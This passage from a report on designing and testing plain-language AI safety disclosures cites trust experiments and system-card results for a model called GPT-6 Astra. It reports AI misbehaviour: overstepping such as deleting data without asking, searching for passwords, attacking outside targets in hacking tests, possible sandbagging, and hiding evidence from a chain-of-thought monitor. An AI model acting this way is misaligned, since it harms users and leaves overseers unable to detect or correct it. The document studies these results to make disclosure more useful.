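People who read that a blurry photograph can change the diagnosis trusted the predictions 6 points more than people who saw no examples, and estimated the accuracy to be about 6 points higher. Disclosing this limitation might be expected to lower both.

However, most of the rise probably didn't come from the limitation itself. The last two introductions in the table differ only in whether they include it, and their averages are 2 points apart, which is well within chance. The examples may have made the system seem more familiar or more thoroughly explained. People may also take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty, but the evidence for this is slight. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes an exploratory survey of 52 people in which a few open comments suggested this. One respondent felt more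 confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by calculating how far each person's ratings were from the system's actual performance. Trust calibration differed significantly between the group that read about the limitation and the group without examples on three of six performance benchmarks. The researchers call the differences inconsistent, so the experiment doesn't establish that the disclosure made people's trust more accurate. The introductions made no significant difference to answers on a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were beforehand and a few other characteristics.

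Which set of 15 cases people saw mattered more than the introductions. The researchers had prepared five sets, and the system was right more often in some than in others. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in trust, but on average 30.6% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance. The introductions explained about another 5% and 3%, respectively. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were.

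The 30.6% is weak evidence for this, because the benchmark itself changes from set to set. Imagine someone who rates every prediction 70 without looking at it. If the system is right in 70% of the cases in one set and 90% in another, that person's distance from the benchmark is

$$|70 - 70| = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad |70 - 90| = 20.$$

The set explains the entire difference between 0 and 20, although the person noticed nothing. The 6.4% is a better guide to how much the cases changed people's minds, and it suggests a modest response.

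Participants never found out whether a prediction was right, so they could judge the system only by its scores and maps. This probably explains why their calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. By contrast, participants in Wischnewski's experiment on certificates could see how well their system performed, and their trust came to depend mainly on that.

Slider ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so the lay participants apparently didn't distinguish these ideas as carefully as researchers do.

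### What each experiment measured

| | Risk cards | Banners about flattery | Introductions to the skin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Fell ($d$ = −0.45) | Fell slightly ($d$ from −0.11 to −0.18) | Rose by 6 points out of 100 compared with no examples |
| Second outcome | Confidence about when to use a chatbot: no reliable change | Feeling in the right and wish to make amends: no reliable change | Distance from real performance: inconsistent changes |
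| Benchmark for the right level of trust | None | None, though the chatbot deserved less trust as an adviser | The system's results on the same cases |
| Better and worse systems | No | No | One system, with sets of cases it handled better or worse |

These results don't conflict, because the warnings differed in content and the researchers measured different things. The cards lowered trust the most, and participants had to read them one at a time, with a five-second delay on each. A banner is easier to ignore, so it more closely resembles the notices on real chatbots.

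None of the three experiments measured reliance. Participants judged scripted conversations, stated their intentions or moved a slider, and nobody had to decide whether to act on a chatbot's advice about their own health. The banner study found a gap between changed opinions and intentions, which is the closest any of the three comes to showing a gap between changed opinions and changed behaviour. People often fail to carry out their intentions, so a warning's effect on behaviour could be smaller still.

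### What the developer does

All these warnings describe how a system behaves. A safety disclosure also covers what its developer does, such as whether outsiders tested the model and what happened when it failed. No published experiment seems to have varied these facts for a developer of general-purpose AI models and measured whether lay readers' trust changed with them. Zhu varied the type of safety audit on labels for a heart-monitoring app and found that patients were indifferent to it, but the labels described a single medical product. Bogucka and colleagues varied the format of a risk assessment but not the company's practices.

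In the closest study, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), 600 people in Singapore rated invented AI companies, each described in five short statements. The table shows how much the most favourable version of a statement raised a company's rating compared with the least favourable. For the statement about data, it shows the version people liked best.

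| Statement about the company | Rise in rating |
|---|---|
| Gives full explanations of how its AI works, instead of none | 1.82 |
| Envisions its technology's benefits for society and listens to customers, instead of neither | 1.52 |
| Follows international industry standards, instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Trains its AI on a large amount of public data, instead of a little | 0.43 |
| Makes AI that copes with many complex environments, instead of only standard ones | 0.14 |

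The largest effect came from telling participants that the company provided explanations, which none of them saw. A careless developer can make that claim as easily as a careful one. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people expect others in society to examine the explanations for them. That is reasonable if somebody does, but the experiment does not show whether people would think less of a company whose explanations turned out to be empty.

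People may still care whether AI works despite the low figure for complex environments, since every company's product could handle standard situations, which may be all that participants expected to need. The statement about standards is the closest to a safety practice, and participants preferred outside rules to a company's own. They valued national standards, worth 0.47 points, about the same as international ones.

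Another experiment varied whether an AI project had safeguards. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people imagined working for a technology company whose most advanced model they believed to have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, average public support for the project was 0.25 when it had safeguards, −0.70 when it had none, and 0.04 when the description didn't mention them. The scenario is far from an ordinary safety page, and the question was about support, not trust. Still, people distinguished between the projects with and without safeguards. Compared with the description that didn't mention safeguards, missing safeguards lowered support more than three times as much as having them raised it. A real developer without a safeguard is unlikely to say so. It can leave the subject out, and readers would then respond as they did to the description that didn't mention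 safeguards, when they supported the project almost as much as when it had them.

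## How to write and test a plain-language AI safety disclosure

A developer that chooses what to put on its safety page can hide a weakness by leaving the subject out. A better page has a fixed place for each fact readers need for the decisions they face, even if the fact is "nobody outside the company tested this".

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Plain language*, a set of general writing guidelines, in 2023. The guidelines include identifying the readers and their purpose, selecting the content those readers need and evaluating the document with them. A companion part on science writing, ISO's *Plain language* (2026), followed in May. Both would help the writer of a safety page, but neither is specific to AI. ISO also recommends plain language to organisations as "an important way to build trust", but a careless developer's disclosure should not build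 trust. A writer who follows the guidelines still has to test whether readers place more trust in the developers that deserve it.

### From readers' decisions to the content of the page

| Decision | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Whether to use the system | How often it goes seriously wrong, and how often the alternatives do |
| Which tasks to give it | Which tasks the testers tried, and where it did worst |
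| What to check | Which failures are most common |
| What to tell a child | How it treats teenagers, and what its safeguards for them don't cover |
| Which policy to support | What outsiders could verify, and what the developer can't detect |

Developers often have these facts but summarise them too broadly to be useful. In its safety overview, for example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in office software. The system card gives a rate for each kind of harm under the default rules on asking for approval: 4.3% for unauthorised transactions, 4.5% for data leaks and 0.0% for destructive actions. Someone who uses the model for office work should therefore mainly check its payments and what it shares.

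A page must also state how hard the test was. OpenAI deliberately made the office tests tricky, and 3.0% of all outcomes were bad. When it replayed ordinary coding tasks, its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of them, a rate nearly 50 times lower. The tests also counted different things, but a reader who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the model.

The choice of comparison matters as much. GPT-6 Astra looks good compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Figures from different documents may not be comparable. The news site Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* helpfully translated a rate of 0.00251 for GPT-5.6 Sol into 1 in 400 tasks. The later GPT-6 Astra card gives the same model's rate as 0.135%, or about 1 in 740, because OpenAI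 had changed the tasks and the list of misbehaviours. Someone who compared GPT-6 Astra's 0.063% with the older figure would think serious misbehaviour had fallen by three-quarters, when the like-for-like fall was about half.

Parents need separate results for teenagers. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. The paper proposes an "AI nutrition label" to make such results accessible to users and parents. An AI judge scored the conversations, and human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That agreement supports the scores, but the label still needs to be tested to find out whether parents who read it know what to tell their children.

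The limits of a developer's own checks may matter more than any score to a voter deciding whether to support mandatory outside testing. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

A page that serves all these readers should therefore cover:

- what the testers tried, and whether the cases were ordinary or deliberately hard;
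- who the testers were, how long they had and whether they could publish freely;
- the result as a count out of a round number, beside the same count for another model;
- what nobody tested;
- what would change the developer's assessment, such as a rate of incidents at which it would withdraw a claim;
- what the reader can do.

Leaving out any of these can make an accurate sentence misleading. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and saw low rates of misbehaviour. It did not consider them substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. "Outside experts tested the model and rarely saw it misbehave" would be true, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

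Advice is better when a test supports it. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This is some evidence for telling a model exactly what is off limits, although hacking challenges are very different from most people's work.

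### One passage, rewritten twice

The safety overview includes the heading "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Under it, OpenAI describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol". Lay readers may not know what "aligned" or "flags" means here, and the passage doesn't give how many flags either model received.

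A writer who wanted to simplify this and reassure people might produce:

> GPT-6 Astra is our most trustworthy model yet. We tested it on more than 54,000 real coding tasks, and it made about half as many serious mistakes as our previous model. You can hand it bigger jobs with confidence.

On the Japanese version of its launch page, OpenAI tells users that they can trust GPT-6 Astra's judgement more than before and leave tasks to it. As support, it cites a test in which the model never went beyond its permitted target. But in the system card, OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit in real use.

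The card also contains the figures needed for a more informative version. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to its last step and had both models redo that step. A monitoring system then graded their behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither model received a grade 4 flag. Counts this small are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

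> We had GPT-6 Astra and our previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from our own staff in a simulation, where neither could do real damage. One of our AI systems then checked for serious overstepping, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged GPT-6 Astra in about 6 of every 10,000 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 13. That system reads the notes a model makes while it works, and GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its notes, so we may have missed more of its overstepping. The tasks came from our staff, so the rates could be different for yours. We didn't test other companies' models. Our system flagged GPT-6 Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and access keys. Before you let GPT-6 Astra work alone, we recommend backing up your files, removing any passwords it doesn't need and telling it exactly what is off limits.

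| OpenAI's overview | Reassuring version | Informative version | Case that supports the informative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Better aligned" | "Most trustworthy" | No overall verdict | Health claims on food, which made shoppers credit products with unrelated qualities |
| "Roughly half as many" | Much the same | 6 and 13 in 10,000 | The drug facts box, which gives absolute risks |
| "Higher-severity misaligned behavior" | "Serious mistakes" | "Serious overstepping", with an example | Risk cards about health chatbots, whose specialist wording confused some readers |
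| Doesn't say who flagged the behaviour | Same | "One of our AI systems" | App privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves |
| Puts the monitoring problem under another heading | Leaves it out | Puts it beside the result | The browser padlock, which many people took for a broader guarantee |
| Leaves out the password searches | Same | Includes them | The Rozerem label, which left out the FDA reviewer's doubts |
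| No advice | "Hand it bigger jobs" | Three precautions | The naloxone label, whose readers can act on every line |

The caveat about the model's notes combines two points that OpenAI reports separately. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging each model's chain of thought, and it found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. Part of the fall in flagged misbehaviour could therefore be due to less evidence in the chain of thought rather than less misbehaviour.

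The rewrite leaves out evaluation awareness because it seems to matter less for this result. GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model did so, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer flags, compared with 53% fewer with all tasks included. Models may suspect a test without writing it down, so the full page should explain the problem once for all the tests.

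The rewrite also lacks a statement of what would change OpenAI's assessment, which only the company could supply. For example, OpenAI might promise to revise the page if monitoring of real use flagged more than 10 tasks in 10,000.

The informative version is about four times as long as the reassuring one, and some readers will stop before they reach the advice. None of the supporting cases involved an AI safety page, so each change is an informed guess until somebody tests it.

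### Testing whether readers understand the page

The developer should first try the page on about ten people, rewrite the sentences that confuse them and try it on ten more, as drug companies do with European leaflets. It should then set pass marks for the final test, with higher ones where a misunderstanding would do more harm. For the passage above, they might be:

| Question | Right answer | Pass mark |
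|---|---|---|
| Ana gives GPT-6 Astra 10,000 tasks like those in the test. About how many would the company's system flag? | 6 | 80% |
| Ben is choosing between GPT-6 Astra and another company's model. Which one does this test show is safer? | It doesn't show this | 80% |
| Chloe thinks the test proves that GPT-6 Astra won't delete her files without asking. Is she right? | No | 90% |
| Dev wants the model to work alone in a folder that contains his bank password. What should he do first? | Remove the password | 90% |

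Under the FDA's rule for nonprescription drug labels, the page would clear a 90% threshold only if at least 279 of 300 readers (93%) answered Dev's question correctly. The test also needs a control group that hasn't seen the page, which the FDA's test doesn't have. Ben's and Chloe's questions test for false beliefs.

A developer that knew the questions could put the four answers in bold and neglect the rest of the disclosure. The test is partly meant to encourage developers to highlight those answers, since the questions cover what readers most need to know. To limit abuse, an outside body could keep a larger bank of questions and choose some only after the developer had finalized the text.

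Omissions are harder to catch, because people can't be confused by a fact they never see. Someone with technical knowledge has to compare the page with the system card and list any important bad news the page leaves out. The Evaluation Cards website makes this easier, because Reuel and colleagues generate its summary and its technical view from the same records.

### Testing whether trust becomes more accurate

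Readers could pass the comprehension test and still trust every developer more after reading its page. Testing for this requires a trial with four groups. Each reader sees one page from an invented developer, in either the old format or the new one, with facts that give either stronger or weaker grounds for trust.

In the stronger set, an outside team might have tested the model for three months with freedom to publish, and the developer might have delayed the release to fix a failure. In the weaker set, the developer might have had its own staff test the model for a week, then released it despite a failure. Both formats must contain the same facts, unlike the formats in the drug facts box trials. A later trial could let the old format omit the bad news, as a real developer might, to measure the benefit of making every item compulsory.

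Suppose the average trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, came out like this:

| | Stronger facts | Weaker facts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old format | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| New format | 61 | 47 | 14 |

The new format would have improved discrimination by 10 points, although average trust fell from 58 to 54.

To work out how many readers the trial needs, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of trust ratings and $n$ the number of readers in each group. Each group's average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The change in discrimination combines four averages, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of $\Delta$ points at the 5% significance level, $\Delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With a standard deviation of 25 and a change of 10 points,

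$$n = \frac{4 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{4 \times 7.84 \times 625}{100} = 196,$$

which makes 784 readers in all. A study that only compared average trust between two groups would need

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 625}{100} = 98$$

per group, or 196 in all. Measuring discrimination therefore takes four times as many people, which may be one reason why so few researchers do it. To detect a change of 5 points, the trial would need 3,136 readers.

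The trial could be smaller if each reader saw both developers' pages in one format, because people who rate one developer highly tend to rate the other highly too. If the correlation between the two ratings were 0.5, 196 readers would be enough. But seeing the pages side by side makes the difference easier to spot than it usually is in everyday reading, so the larger trial better shows how someone would respond to a single page.

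An experiment on another question shows that a trial of this size is feasible. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 Americans online and asked for their opinions, including how far safety testing can prevent harm, before and after they read several pages about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference, so a safety page probably needn't avoid phrases like "GPT-6 Astra searched". Articles about severe dangers did change people's views, so the method could detect a change. A trial of safety pages should include a similar check, such as a page with facts so bad that nearly any attentive reader would distrust the developer.

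Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50. Paying 784 people at that rate would cost about $13,000, a trivial amount for a large AI developer.

They excluded people who scored below 7 out of 9 on reading questions, which left 815. A trial of formats should instead analyse everyone, because a clearer format would help more weak readers pass such a test, and the groups left after exclusions would no longer be comparable. Even in their study, the rule excluded 25 of 200 readers of one packet about language models and 38 of 200 readers of another that differed only in wording.

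Experts disagree about which real developers are safer, and some will disagree about the invented ones too. Before the trial, the researchers could show both developers' facts in each pair to 20 specialists with different views about AI risk, and use only the pairs where at least 18 agree on which developer is safer. This excludes contested cases, so the trial can't show how well readers would handle them.

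Good practices may not make a model less dangerous, so researchers shouldn't present the trial as proof that readers can predict disasters. Where a rate exists, as with the coding flags, researchers can also ask readers to estimate it.

### Few readers, behaviour and memory

Most users will never open the page. If 2% of users read it and their discrimination improves by 10 points, the average improvement across all users is only 0.2 points. The page may still be worth having for the parents, journalists and buyers who look for it, especially if links to it appear where people make decisions, such as the screen where they give an AI agent access to their files.

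The page may also reassure people who never open it, as a privacy policy may. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) warns that readers of news articles written with AI may scroll past a disclosure and assume from its presence that the publisher is being open. Researchers can test whether a link alone raises trust by showing one group a chatbot's start screen with a link to a safety page and another group the same screen without it. Detecting a 10-point difference in trust takes only 98 people in each group.

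Researchers should measure behaviour as well as trust ratings. Participants could manage a practice account with a few dollars of real money and choose whether to give an AI assistant full access, which is faster, or approve each payment themselves. The weaker developer's assistant would make unauthorised payments more often. The researchers would record whether participants restricted that assistant more than the stronger developer's.

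A yes-or-no choice needs a larger sample than a trust rating. When about half of people choose each option, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, twice the figure used above. Detecting a 10-point change then requires four times as many people, or 3,136. With 784 people, the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 20 points.

Someone may read a safety page weeks before they need it, so the researchers should repeat the questions after about two weeks. If 30% of participants don't return, the researchers would have to start with 1,120 to finish with 784.

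The trial also needs enough people with low literacy for researchers to report their results separately. If they made up a third of the 784 participants, the researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more among them. To detect a 10-point change, they would need 784 people from this group alone. Recruiting only through online panels would probably miss many of them, so researchers should also recruit at libraries and adult education classes.

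### Who should run the tests

Developers are well placed to run the comprehension test because they can correct a confusing sentence the next day, but a conflict of interest makes them poorly suited to run the trust trial. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* reports that people trusted news less after a detailed AI disclosure than after a single line, and that the single line did not lower trust compared with no disclosure. A company that got a similar result for its safety page would have a commercial reason to publish only the single line.

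Because the developers in the trust trial are invented, one trial could serve the whole industry. A university or a consumer regulator could run it and publish a template, much as the FDA did with the naloxone label. A government that wants people to adopt AI might also prefer a reassuring page, so whoever runs the trial should publish the plan beforehand and the results regardless of what they show. If developers pay for the trial, the fee shouldn't depend on the result.

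A full trial with a two-week follow-up would be too slow to repeat for every release. Once a template had passed the trial, each developer could fill it in, run the comprehension test and have an outside specialist compare the page with the system card.

The page would also need a date and a list of changes. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. A developer would have to repeat the comprehension test only when a correction changes the right answer to one of the questions.
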